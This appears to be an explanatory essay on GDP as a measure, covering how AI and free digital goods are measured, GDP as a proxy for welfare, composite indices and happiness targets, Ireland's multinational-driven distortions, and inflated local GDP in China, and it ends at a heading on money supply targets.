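Many digital products are free, and a free service has no weight of its own in GDP, however many people use it. New products with a price cause a related problem because they have no earlier price to compare it with. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that the official US price index for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it left out mobile phones. The GDP-B project tries to fill such gaps by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up a product. Trammell thinks a perfect survey of this kind would solve the problem of new goods, but not the path dependence.

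A product's effect on real GDP also depends on its price when it first appears. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post imagined a pill that adds thirty healthy years to people's lives. If the pill starts out expensive and gradually gets cheaper, it raises GDP growth as more people buy it. If it is very cheap from the first day, it adds almost nothing, and GDP may even fall as health care spending collapses.

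AI output has features of both cases. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates the value that AI computation adds in the United States. In dollars, it grew by about 145% a year in 2024 and 2025 and reached $251 billion. Adjusted for quality, it grew by about 2,600% a year.

To make that adjustment, they tracked the cheapest available model at each level of benchmark performance and chained the monthly price changes with Fisher's formula. The price per token (a fragment of text) fell by about 97% a year. Because answers also became longer, the effective price fell by less, 94% a year, so a dollar bought about sixteen times as much a year later.

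Hardly any of this shows up in headline growth. Much AI output is an intermediate good. When a law firm pays for a model to draft contracts, GDP includes the firm's services to its final customers but does not count the model's work separately. Prices for a given level of quality are also falling almost as fast as output is rising, so AI's share of spending grows much more slowly than its output. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed straight into final goods, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that AI mismeasurement is yet large enough to change the headline numbers materially.

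Their quality-adjusted figure should be read as cautiously as GDP. At 2023 prices, it puts AI's value added in 2025 at $31 trillion, roughly the size of the whole US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, just as nobody would have bought 100 computers at 1,000 each. They stress that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. The figure is best read as an estimate of how fast AI capacity is growing, and it gives little idea of what that capacity is worth.

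Productivity growth may also be slow simply because the large gains from AI have not happened yet. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* argues that such gains usually come when firms reorganise production around a new tool. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors became only a little more efficient until their owners redesigned the floor plans decades later. Headline GDP alone can't show whether gains have yet to happen or have been mismeasured, which is one reason to collect better data on where firms use AI and what they invest in it. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes adding such data to the US national accounts.

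Earlier studies of computers and the internet found some mismeasurement, but too little to explain weak productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could be different because it may replace human labour, whereas earlier technologies mostly made workers more productive. If so, AI prices might stop falling so fast once AI competes directly with paid workers, and growth that GDP had missed could start to appear in it quite abruptly.

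Trammell is less sure that real GDP would grow explosively at all. The standard calculation gives explosive growth if robots could make everything, including more robots. But the same robots might also invent a stream of new goods whose output grows slowly at first, and people might shift their spending to those goods. He also gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, comes to dominate spending and holds GDP growth down. His median forecast is that growth peaks at about ten times its current rate, with enormous uncertainty in both directions. Slow growth in real GDP would therefore not show that AI had failed to transform production. Trammell would choose a different measure for each question, such as energy consumption to track how fast civilisation is using up its physical resources.

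## GDP as a measure of welfare

Governments and newspapers usually treat GDP as a measure of welfare as well as production. They present a rise as good news for the country and rank nations by GDP per person as though people lived best in the countries at the top. Simon Kuznets, the economist who produced the first official American figures, objected to this use from the start because he had compiled them for a different purpose.

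### Kuznets's warning

By 1932 the US economy had been shrinking for three years, and nobody in Washington knew by how much. Senator Robert La Follette believed that more federal spending would help end the Depression, but deciding where the money should go required better figures. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), this need was one reason for the Senate resolution that directed the Department of Commerce to estimate national income. Simon Kuznets, of the National Bureau of Economic Research, managed the study, and the Senate received it in January 1934.

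In *National Income, 1929-1932*, Kuznets (1934) added up the market value of the goods and services Americans had produced and subtracted the materials and equipment used up in producing them. By this definition, national income fell by 53% between 1929 and 1932. Prices had also fallen, and after roughly adjusting for them, Kuznets estimated that production had dropped by 30 to 40%.

Kuznets expected people to misuse national income figures. In passages from his Senate report that Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reproduces, he complained of readers who infer that a 30% fall in national income means a 30% fall in welfare, or that a nation with twice the income of another is twice "as well off". He thought numbers were especially open to this misuse because "the definiteness of the result suggests, often misleadingly, a precision and simplicity" that the economy lacks.

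In his best-known sentence, Simon Kuznets warned that a country's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above". The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* gives this wording, but many people who quote it leave out "as defined above". Those words matter because Kuznets was objecting to inferences from one particular definition, and he later tried to bring the definition closer to welfare. In 1937 he wanted to subtract all armaments spending, which modern GDP includes, from national income. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle on why he lost the argument. With war approaching, the president would soon need a measure of everything the country could produce, and Kuznets's version would have shown the economy shrinking as factories switched from cars to tanks.

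### What GDP leaves out

Kuznets excluded unpaid work in the home because he considered it part of family life rather than "the business life of the nation". Statisticians still exclude most of it, so a home-cooked meal adds only the value of the groceries to GDP.

GDP does not count leisure, so if everyone gave up their holidays to work, GDP would rise with no deduction for the lost holidays. Because GDP per person is a mean, it also does not depend on how a given total income is distributed. If one person in a group of ten got a pay rise large enough to double the group's total income, the group's GDP per person would double, even though the other nine earned no more than before.

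The "gross" in GDP means that statisticians do not subtract the wear on machines and buildings, which Kuznets did subtract. They do not subtract the depletion of nature either. A country that sells its oil adds the proceeds to GDP, with no deduction for the depleted reserves. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a United Nations report by an independent expert group that the secretary-general appointed, gives an example from Eastern Africa. Median GDP per person there rose from $509 to $846 a year, while an index of how much of the region's original biodiversity survives fell from 73% to 68%.

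Economists have known about these gaps for decades. In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi reviewed them and urged statisticians to shift their emphasis from measuring production to measuring people's well-being, and to report whether that well-being could last. The 2026 UN group, which also included Stiglitz, made much the same case.

GDP may still be a good proxy for welfare despite what it omits. A step count omits diet and sleep, but it would still track health well if people who walked more also ate and slept better. Similarly, GDP per person could omit health and still track welfare if people in richer countries lived longer. Economists can check whether they do, and by how much.

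### How closely GDP tracks welfare

The most thorough check is Jones and Klenow's *Beyond GDP?* (2016). They imagine someone about to live a whole life in some country without knowing whether it will be rich or poor, long or short. They then ask what share of American consumption would make that person indifferent between the United States and, say, France. A score of 90% means that life in France is as good as life in the United States would be if every American consumed 10% less.

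The calculation assumes that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Someone with an even chance of consuming 10,000 or 40,000 a year would therefore settle for a certain 20,000, although the average of the gamble is 25,000. This is why inequality lowers the score. In the simplest version, the score λ is given by

log λ = *u* × (*e* − *e*ᵤₛ)/*e*ᵤₛ + log(*c*/*c*ᵤₛ) + (*v* − *v*ᵤₛ) − ½(σ² − σ²ᵤₛ)

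where *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption, *v* is the value of leisure and σ is the spread of consumption (the standard deviation of its logarithm). The factor *u* is the value of a year of life in the country concerned. Jones and Klenow set it so that a 40-year-old American's remaining life is worth $6 million, in line with research on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. At French living standards, this makes a life that is 1% longer worth about as much as 4.5% more consumption.

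France's GDP per person in 2005 was 67% of the American figure. A fuller version of the calculation adjusts this percentage using household surveys.

| | France | United States | Multiplies the French score by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 80.1 | 77.4 | 1.17 |
| Consumption as a share of income | 79% | 90% | 0.86 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 | 1.09 |
| Inequality of consumption (σ) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 1.11 |
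| Inequality of hours worked (standard deviation) | 747 | 1,091 | 1.13 |

Once longer lives, shorter working hours and greater equality are included, welfare in France is 92% of the American level, which closes most of the gap that GDP suggests. On these figures, the French produced about 10% more than Americans per hour worked.

Even so, GDP per person tracks welfare closely in the study as a whole. The correlation between the two is 0.98 across the 13 countries with suitable surveys, and 0.96 across 152 countries, for which Jones and Klenow had to use cruder data. The correlation between their growth rates is 0.97 over nine countries. If anything, GDP understated progress. In seven countries with surveys from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, welfare grew faster than income, at 3.1% a year compared with 2.1%, mainly because people were living longer.

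Yet the median gap between a country's welfare and its income, both relative to the American level, is about 35% in the smaller group, and the typical gap is about 27% in the larger one. Gaps this large are compatible with a worldwide correlation of 0.98 because incomes differ so much between countries. The average American's income was more than 64 times the average Malawian's, so an error of a third hardly affects a comparison between those two, but it can change which of two countries with similar incomes ranks higher. In 2007, Norway's GDP per person was 113% of the American level and France's was 70%, but France scored 92% for welfare and Norway 81%. Jones and Klenow publish separate figures for nine countries with incomes above 70% of the American level, and the correlation between income and welfare among them is roughly −0.3. They chose countries that make interesting cases, so the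 correlation would probably be higher across all rich countries.

Some of the gaps between GDP and measured welfare reflect the limits of the welfare measure as much as those of GDP. Norway scores badly mainly because it was consuming less than half its income and saving much of its oil revenue, which will pay for consumption later. Singapore had 117% of American income but 57% of American welfare, also largely because its people were consuming only 43% of what they produced. Norway's savings arguably belong in any account of how well off the country is.

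GDP was a poor measure of welfare in Botswana because it did not capture a large fall in life expectancy. Income per person grew by 6.3% a year between 1980 and 2007, one of the fastest rates in the world, while AIDS helped to cut life expectancy from 60 years to 52. By 2007, Botswana's income per person was 25% of the American level, but its welfare was only 4%.

The correlation is partly built in, because Jones and Klenow start from consumption, which makes up most of GDP. They also leave out illness, crime, political freedom and the natural environment, and they assume that everyone has the same tastes. Changing their assumptions about the value of life, leisure or risk moves the median gap between about 30% and 45%, so the gap does not result from any single assumption. On this evidence, GDP per person is a good guide to whether a country's welfare is high or low, but it is unreliable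 for small differences or for changes that come mainly through health.

### Why the weights decide the answer

Jones and Klenow had to decide how much consumption a year of life is worth, and anyone who combines different aspects of welfare into one number has to make a similar choice. Suppose country A scores 0.9 on income and 0.5 on health, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and country B scores 0.6 on income and 0.75 on health.

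| Method | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.675 | A |
| 0.4 on income, 0.6 on health | 0.66 | 0.69 | B |
| Equal weights, different health scale | 0.617 | 0.633 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.671 | 0.671 | Neither |

Every row uses the same data. A leads when income gets more than about 45% of the weight, and B leads otherwise.

The third row shows that equal weights are not neutral. Suppose the health score measures life expectancy, with 0 for 40 years and 1 for 80 years. People in A then live for 60 years and people in B for 70. If the statistician starts the scale at 50 years instead, each year of life adds more to the score. A's health score drops to 0.33 and B's only to 0.67, so B overtakes A although the weights are still equal.

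The last row multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which penalises a country for being very weak in one area. In an ordinary average, high income can offset any amount of ill health at a constant rate. The Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* argues that health, education and the environment often bring diminishing returns and that such linear averages can distort country rankings.

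The UN group distinguishes two broad ways of choosing weights. One is to derive them from the data, for example with principal components analysis, which finds the combination of indicators that captures the most variation between countries. This can condense a large table well, but how much an indicator varies or moves together with others does not determine how much it matters to people. The UN group also points out that this approach leaves the value judgements implicit.

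The other is to choose weights on ethical or conceptual grounds, which the group divides into three methods. Equal weights, as in the UN's Human Development Index, are easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary". Asking experts, policymakers or the public makes the judgements explicit, but the answers depend on how the question is framed and who is asked. Researchers can also try to infer the weights from people's preferences, using either the choices they make or how their reported life satisfaction varies with income, health and other factors. Jones and Klenow use this last method, as do Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues, who build up an "equivalent income" by adding life expectancy and inequality in stages.

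Preference-based weights have the best justification of the three because they come from the people whose welfare is in question, but they do not remove the problem. In their main results, Jones and Klenow find that American welfare is 106 times Malawian welfare. For this figure, they value the years that Malawians lose to early death at the worth of a year in Malawi, which is low because people there consume so little. If they value the lost years at the American rate instead, the ratio is 796. Both versions use the same surveys and theory of preferences, and economists regard both as legitimate ways to measure a difference in welfare.

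### Dashboards and headline numbers

Weights affect the ranking only when the indicators rank countries differently. If country C scored 0.95 on income and 0.8 on health, it would rank above A and B under any positive weights, and readers could see this from the scores alone. A dashboard, which reports several indicators side by side, therefore shows the ranking when all the indicators give the same order, and avoids a disputed choice of weights when they don't.

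Britain's Office for National Statistics tracks a dashboard of 59 measures of national well-being and publishes seven headline measures every quarter. Its *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (September 2026) reports that real GDP per head and the share of energy from low-carbon sources had risen. Fewer people reported low life satisfaction than five years earlier, during the pandemic. But self-reported health had worsened, more young people were out of work, education and training, and only about one person in four trusted the government, much as before. A health minister can see the decline in health from these separate measures, whereas a single index would hide it. But voters can't learn from them whether life in Britain has improved overall, and politicians on either side can quote the indicators that suit them.

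The UN group proposes a dashboard for every country, with 31 indicators in four parts:

- Five cover what the group calls foundational principles. They include deaths in conflict, violence against women and greenhouse gas emissions.
- Fourteen cover current well-being, from household income and healthy life expectancy to loneliness and the time people spend on unpaid care.
- Six cover equity and inclusion, such as the wealth share of the richest 1%.
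- Six cover sustainability, which the group measures through the stocks that future well-being depends on, including buildings and machinery, trust between people, and natural resources.

Nearly half of the indicators come from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries can start immediately. At a meeting in July 2026, Mexico said it had already mapped 21 of the 31. Data for several of the others arrive two to four years late, whereas GDP comes out every quarter. The group thinks this speed partly explains GDP's influence.

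The group also made a case for a headline number. When one indicator on a dashboard improves and another gets worse, the dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall. GDP's narrowness is partly a strength, because it yields one figure that people can easily quote and compare. People the group consulted warned that an overly complex alternative could leave GDP as the default. The group recommended developing a small number of headline indicators to publish alongside GDP, but after long discussion its members could not agree on any, and they sketched two options.

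The first adjusts household disposable income per person for inequality. It would lower the figure for countries less equal than a fixed reference level and raise it for more equal ones. The group leaves the formula open, but a common choice is to multiply income by one minus the Gini index, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one person has everything. If the result is scaled so that a country with a Gini of 0.4 keeps its original figure, a country with an income of 20,000 would score about 23,300 with a Gini of 0.3 and about 16,700 with a Gini of 0.5. The necessary data are widely available, but the size of the adjustment depends on how much a society dislikes inequality. The index would also leave out health and the environment.

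The second option starts from the first and reduces the score further wherever a country falls below a benchmark in health, environmental quality or some other area. The penalties are supposed to reflect people's own preferences. This option comes closer to what most people mean by welfare. Researchers have estimated the necessary weight for life expectancy, but the measure cannot be finished until someone estimates the weights still missing for some of the other areas.

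Governments are no closer to agreement. The UN appointed Spain and Guyana to lead intergovernmental talks, which they opened in May 2026. A call for contributions that summer drew more than 160 submissions. According to the United Nations (2026), the September paper based on these submissions recorded that some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single composite index. The talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia, with a roadmap that leads to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

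### Happiness as a target

One way to avoid choosing weights is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Each person weighs income, health and everything else when answering, and the government can try to raise the average. In the paper *A happy choice*, the economists Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark, Christian Krekel and Richard Layard argued for wellbeing as the goal of government. In a reply, Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball supported collecting such data but doubted that the answers cover everything people care about.

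Some of the evidence comes from surveys about hypothetical choices. People were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to predict that it would make them happier or more satisfied. This suggests that measuring welfare by reported satisfaction gives income less weight than people do. GDP probably gives it more weight than people do.

A draft of the reply also applied Goodhart's law. The final paper left the passage out, but Kimball published it on his blog, Supply Side Liberal, as *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*. It argues that a satisfaction score with the wrong weights may be a good proxy today but will stop being one when a government targets it. Because budgets are limited, a government that tries to raise the score will move money towards whatever the score overweights. If people's answers give too little weight to the future or to foreigners, for example,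 the government will spend too little on education or foreign aid.

Suppose a government has a budget of 100 to divide between present comforts and education. Each has diminishing returns, with spending of *x* producing a benefit of √*x*. People care about the two equally, so their wellbeing is the average of the two benefits. But when they report their satisfaction, they give present comforts a weight of 0.8 and education only 0.2.

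While the government splits the money evenly, the survey tracks wellbeing exactly. With a budget of 100, wellbeing and reported satisfaction are both 7.07, and if the budget doubles, both rise to 10. If the budget stays at 100 and the government maximises reported satisfaction instead, it will spend 94 on comforts and 6 on education. Reported satisfaction then rises to 8.25, but wellbeing falls to 6.06, even though the government meant well and nobody lied to the survey or manipulated the results.

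Benjamin and his co-authors conclude that a single survey question is safe as a target only if its score cannot rise while overall wellbeing falls. GDP would also fail this very strict standard. The damage also depends on how wrong the weights are. If people's answers gave comforts a weight of 0.55 and education 0.45, the government would spend about 60 on comforts and 40 on education, and wellbeing would fall by only half a per cent. A satisfaction target could therefore still serve people better than a GDP target if its weights were closer to people's own. Benjamin and his co-authors consider it an open question whether its weights are closer. They prefer to ask about many aspects of wellbeing separately and combine the answers using the trade-offs that people say they would make.

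## GDP distorted in Ireland and China

GDP can be badly wrong even as a measure of production. In Ireland, a few multinational companies have moved it by huge amounts as a side effect of trying to cut their tax bills or avoid tariffs. In China, local officials have deliberately pushed it up because their careers depended on it. Whether the distortion is deliberate affects what statisticians can do about it.

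### How Ireland grew by 26%

In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported that real GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015, up from the 7.8% it had reported four months earlier. Employment had risen by only about 3%. The American economist Paul Krugman called the new figure "leprechaun economics".

Most of the jump came from multinationals that had moved intellectual property, such as patents and software rights, into Irish subsidiaries. The CSO doesn't name companies, but outside economists traced much of the change to Apple, which had reorganised its Irish subsidiaries at the start of the year.

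A patent held in Ireland affects GDP through contract manufacturing, in which a company pays a factory in another country to make goods that the company owns throughout production. International accounting rules count the sale of those goods in the owner's country, even if the goods never go there.

Suppose an Irish subsidiary owns the design of a phone. It pays a Chinese factory 200 for parts and assembly and sells the phone in Germany for 600. The difference of 400 counts as value added in Ireland. If a subsidiary in Bermuda owned the design last year, the 400 counted toward Bermuda's GDP. Moving the design to Ireland adds 400 to Irish GDP, although the same workers in the same factory still make the same phone.

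The CSO had applied the rules correctly, and nobody had falsified anything. The companies were responding to Ireland's low corporation tax and to an international crackdown on profits that no country taxed, and the change in GDP was a side effect.

### Modified national income and modified demand

Gross national income (GNI) corrects part of the distortion in GDP. It counts the income of a country's residents wherever they earn it, so it roughly subtracts the profits that belong to foreigners.

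Suppose the phone design loses 250 in value each year as it becomes outdated, and the subsidiary pays 20 in Irish tax. The subsidiary's profit is then 400 − 250 − 20 = 130, which belongs to the foreign parent. GNI excludes this profit, but Irish GNI is still 400 − 130 = 270 higher than before. Like GDP, GNI is gross, so it includes the 250 of depreciation even though the foreign owner bears that cost.

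Modified gross national income, or GNI*, removes this as well. The CSO has published it since 2017, on the advice of a review group chaired by the governor of Ireland's central bank. GNI* subtracts the depreciation on relocated intellectual property and on leasing companies' aircraft, as well as the profits of foreign companies that have moved little more than their headquarters to Ireland. In the phone example, GNI* rises by the 20 paid in tax, which the Irish government can spend.

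The CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026) put Ireland's GDP at €602.4 billion and its GNI* at €334.0 billion. A government debt of €200 billion would be 33% of GDP but 60% of GNI*, so a lender who looked only at GDP would greatly overestimate Ireland's ability to repay.

GNI* comes out only once a year, so Irish economists use modified domestic demand (MDD) for quarterly figures. MDD adds up personal, government and investment spending but leaves out purchases of intellectual property and of aircraft for leasing. It also leaves out exports, where much of the distortion occurs. According to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, the government has long cautioned against using GDP to measure growth and prefers MDD.

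MDD measures spending, however, and is a poor measure of production. It rises when a family buys an imported car, but not when a brewery exports more beer. Multinationals still affect it when they build factories or data centres in Ireland. The finance minister, Simon Harris, conceded in gov.ie's *Tánaiste welcomes continued solid performance of domestic economy in Q3* (2025) that MDD's 5% growth in the year to the third quarter of 2025 "may overstate" how well the domestic economy was doing.

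### The swings of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, multinationals rushed exports to the United States before new tariffs took effect. In its *Quarterly National Accounts and International Accounts Quarter 4 2025*, the Central Statistics Office (CSO) first estimated GDP growth for the year at 12.3%, but it later cut this to 8.0%. It lowered its estimate of growth in modified domestic demand (MDD) only from 4.9% to 4.7%. GDP then contracted for two quarters before rebounding, according to The Irish Times' *Irish economic growth stalls slightly in second quarter* (2026).

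The table shows successive estimates of how much GDP and MDD changed from one quarter to the next in the first half of 2026. The CSO's earliest estimates do not include MDD.

| Estimate published in | First quarter: GDP | First quarter: MDD | Second quarter: GDP | Second quarter: MDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | −2.0% | | | |
| June | −12.1% | +0.6% | | |
| July | −7.0% | +0.3% | +3.9% | |
| September | −7.8% | +1.4% | +10.2% | −0.8% |

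The June figure, from the CSO's *Gross Domestic Product fell by 12.1% in Q1 2026* (2026), was the first full estimate for the quarter. It showed a 35% fall in industrial output, which the CSO revised to 12% a month later. The CSO's *Quarterly National Accounts and International Accounts Quarter 2 2026* (2026) explains why the second-quarter figure also changed so much. The preliminary estimate relied mainly on output data, and the later one added spending data and further company surveys. When a few firms account for so much of a country's output, a handful of survey returns can shift the national total by several percentage points.

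Quarterly GDP is a poor guide to how Ireland is doing. In the first quarter GDP fell steeply while personal spending rose, and in the second GDP rose sharply while modified domestic demand (MDD) fell because of lower investment. From the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026, a span of ten quarters, GDP changed by an average of 4.5% a quarter, up or down, and MDD by 1.0%, according to the Central Statistics Office's September data. The two moved in opposite directions in six of those quarters.

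Subtracting foreign profits does not help much over such short periods. Gross national product, which is close to GNI, rose by 5.9% in the first quarter of 2026 and fell by 5.0% in the second, while GDP did nearly the opposite. Recorded income flowing to foreign owners halved in the first quarter and doubled in the second.

The CSO published *Quarterly National Accounts and International Accounts Quarter 3 2026* (2026) on 4 December. Irish GDP grew by another 5.9% in the third quarter, after changes of −7.7% and +10.7% in the two earlier quarters, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026). Employment rose by 0.9%. The Irish Times' *GDP continues to rise, but pace of economic growth begins to slow* (2026) described the increases in pay and personal spending as moderate.

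Ireland's figures also distort those of the whole euro area. In June, Eurostat revised euro-area growth in the first quarter from +0.1% to −0.2%, mainly because of Ireland. It now puts the figure at zero. *Ireland's economy shrank so much, it dragged the entire eurozone into reverse* (Walsh, 2026) quotes an economist at Oxford Economics who put growth without Ireland at a steady 0.2% or so a quarter. In the third quarter, Ireland raised the euro-area figure instead. Ireland accounts for a little under 4% of euro-area GDP, so its growth of 5.9% contributed about 0.2 percentage points, or half of the 0.4% that Eurostat reported for the whole area.

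### Why a few large firms defeat averaging

In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011), the French economist Xavier Gabaix explained why the ups and downs of individual businesses need not cancel out, even in a country with hundreds of thousands of them, such as Ireland. An economy is "granular" when some of its firms are so large that their individual fortunes noticeably change the national total.

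Growth in total output is the average of the firms' growth rates, each weighted by the firm's share *s* of the total. If the growth rates vary independently with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the total's growth is

σ × √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … )

Suppose there are a million firms and σ is 12% a year. If the firms are all the same size, the square root is 1/1,000 and total output varies by only 0.012%. But firm sizes are extremely unequal. In many countries they roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of its size, and so on. The largest firm then has about 7% of total output, the square root is about 0.09, and total output varies by about 1.1%, nearly ninety times as much as when the firms are equal in size.

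Gabaix estimated that events specific to the hundred largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in US growth. That share is open to dispute, partly because large firms tend to be less volatile than small ones. The effect of large firms on GDP is much clearer in Ireland, where sectors dominated by multinationals produced 50.4% of value added in 2025, according to the CSO. If a company that produces a tenth of the country's GDP moves half its output to a subsidiary abroad, GDP falls by 5%, even if the rest of the economy is unchanged.

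The Irish firms are also not independent of each other. Drug companies all faced the threat of American tariffs at the same time, so they all shipped early and then cut back. Adding more firms would not average out this swing, because they would all share it.

### Growth targets and promotion in China

China's government announces a national growth target each March. Provinces usually set higher targets, and cities and counties often set theirs higher still. For decades the Communist Party, which controls promotions, treated fast local growth as a sign of a competent official. Economists call this a promotion tournament because officials in similar posts compete for a limited number of higher posts.

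In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou tested whether economic growth affected the careers of China's provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. But in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no sign that growth helped members of the party's elite to rise, though connections to senior leaders did. These findings may both be partly right, since Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan compared several levels of government in *Does Performance Matter?* (2018) and found that growth mattered more for promotion at the lower levels.

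An official who wants a higher GDP figure can invent one. Until 2019, China's local statistics offices calculated local GDP, and they answered to the local leaders whose performance the figure measured. In 2007, Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning province and later premier, told the American ambassador that these figures were "man-made". He said he watched electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending instead. In 2018, the government of Inner Mongolia admitted that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist.

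An official can also raise GDP without falsifying figures, by spending money on wasteful projects. If a city borrows a billion yuan to build a road, the construction adds to GDP in full, whether or not anyone uses the road. The debt remains after the official has been promoted. Michael Pettis, an economist who has long worked in Beijing, argues that GDP growth in China is therefore an input to the system, with the government choosing the rate in advance and local authorities borrowing and building until they reach it.

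*GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (Changjiang Lyu and colleagues, 2018) compares local growth in China with the targets that local governments had announced. Far more results fell just above the target than just below it, which reflects officials' interest in meeting it. Officials could produce this pattern by inventing figures or by spending more at the last minute, so it does not show which they did.

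### Comparing Chinese GDP with tax records

Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song estimated the size of the exaggeration in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019). They started from the gap between the national GDP figure and the higher total of the provinces' figures. The gap arose because the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing distrusted the local reports and marked them down. Its corrections had averaged about 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s. The excess was in industrial output and investment, which had their own targets.

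Chen and his co-authors then tested whether the corrections were large enough by re-estimating the output of industry, wholesalers and retailers from value-added tax receipts. The tax authorities collect this tax through a national invoice system, and a firm has to pay it even on sales it reports but never made. As a second check, the researchers used indicators that local officials had less reason or ability to manipulate, including electricity use, rail freight, trade and satellite measurements of night-time light.

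Both methods suggested that local exaggeration grew after 2008 while Beijing's corrections did not keep up. By these estimates, national growth between 2008 and 2016 was about 1.7 percentage points a year lower than the official figures. Over eight years, that would make the economy about 12% smaller than reported.

The estimate depends on tax receipts, electricity use and freight keeping their old relation to output. Tax receipts can fall behind output because the government cuts rates or firms get better at evasion. Electricity use and freight can fall behind because an economy is moving from steel to software, as China's was after 2008. An estimate based on the old relations would then understate growth.

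In *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017), Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used similar data and reached the opposite conclusion. They used night lights to decide how much weight to give each of Li Keqiang's favoured indicators. The evidence that local officials exaggerated is strong, since several governments admitted it and the provincial totals did not add up to the national figure. It is much less clear how wrong the national figure was after Beijing's corrections.

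### Night lights and autocracies

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez used satellite measurements of light at night to look for exaggerated GDP growth around the world. Growing economies generally give off more light from streets, buildings and factories. Satellites record this light the same way everywhere, and the measurements don't depend on governments' own reports.

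Martínez compared growth in light with growth in reported GDP in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, and used Freedom House's ratings to measure how authoritarian each country was. He wanted to see whether the ratio of GDP growth to light growth differed between democracies and autocracies. Suppose that when light grows by 10%, democracies typically report 3% more GDP and autocracies report 4%. Then either the autocracies produce more output for the same increase in light, or they are overstating their growth by about a third.

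He estimated that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35%. An autocracy that grew by 4% a year would then report 5.4%, and after twenty years its reported GDP would be about 31% too high.

The main objection is that autocracies may differ from democracies in ways that change how light relates to output. They may have more mining, fewer suburbs, or weaker statistical offices that make honest mistakes. The satellites of that period also could not detect further brightening in already very bright city centres. Martínez allowed for many such differences between countries, and the gap remained.

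His better answer is that the gap appeared where governments had a motive to exaggerate. Very poor countries qualify for cheap loans from the World Bank, so their governments gain little by looking richer. He found no gap among these countries until they became too rich to qualify. The gap was also concentrated in the parts of GDP hardest for outsiders to check, such as investment and government spending. Differences in suburbs or mining would not easily explain this pattern.

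The 35% is an average over many regimes, though, not an estimate for China specifically. Night-time lights are also informative only because no official's career depends on them. If the party promoted mayors for brightness, they would install more lights whether or not the economy had grown.

### What China has changed

The party told its personnel departments in 2013 to stop judging local officials by GDP alone, and Shanghai dropped its growth target in 2015. More importantly, the National Bureau of Statistics took over calculating provincial GDP in 2019. The accompanying revision cut Tianjin's reported 2018 GDP by nearly 30%.

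China's government still sets a national growth target, although it set none in 2020 because of the pandemic. From 2023 to 2025 it aimed for "around 5%" each year and initially reported growth of 5.2%, 5.0% and 5.0%. These results do not prove that anyone altered the figures, since a government that controls the banks can expand credit when growth falls short. For 2026 it lowered its target to a range of 4.5% to 5%, which leaves it a little more room to report a disappointing year.

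### Is GDP hard to game?

Some defenders of GDP argue that it is a poor example of Goodhart's law because a government cannot inflate a whole economy's output as easily as the Soviet factory met its target with one giant nail. They also argue that better measures of welfare move closely with GDP, so its errors rarely change policy.

The objection is partly right. China's output has grown enormously since the 1980s, and even the most pessimistic of these estimates removes only a small part of that growth. GDP also draws on many separate records, including tax returns, customs forms and household surveys, and a false figure in one tends to conflict with the others. Such conflicts made it possible for Chen and his co-authors to look for the exaggeration. A finance minister in a country with an independent statistical office would find it very hard to add two percentage points to growth by fraud.

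But much of that protection comes from the institutions around the number. In China, the people with most to gain from high local GDP also controlled the offices that calculated it. Even independent offices would not stop an official from building a road that nobody uses, which is the closest thing in the national accounts to the giant nail. Accountants would record the road accurately.

A metric can fail without anyone gaming it, as Ireland's GDP did when it stopped tracking the domestic economy. The Central Statistics Office is independent, and the companies did not care about GDP. The distortion could also affect policy. A central banker who believed that the euro area had shrunk by 0.2% at the start of 2026 would have had a reason to cut interest rates, but that reason disappeared once Ireland was excluded.

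Irish statisticians could largely fix the problem by publishing a different measure, because no company gains from a higher GNI* or MDD. They may have to adjust it again if companies find new ways to arrange their taxes. A new measure would not have been enough in China, because officials who competed over GDP would compete over whatever replaced it. Beijing therefore had to change who calculated the figure and how much an official's career depended on it.

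## Money supply targets in Britain

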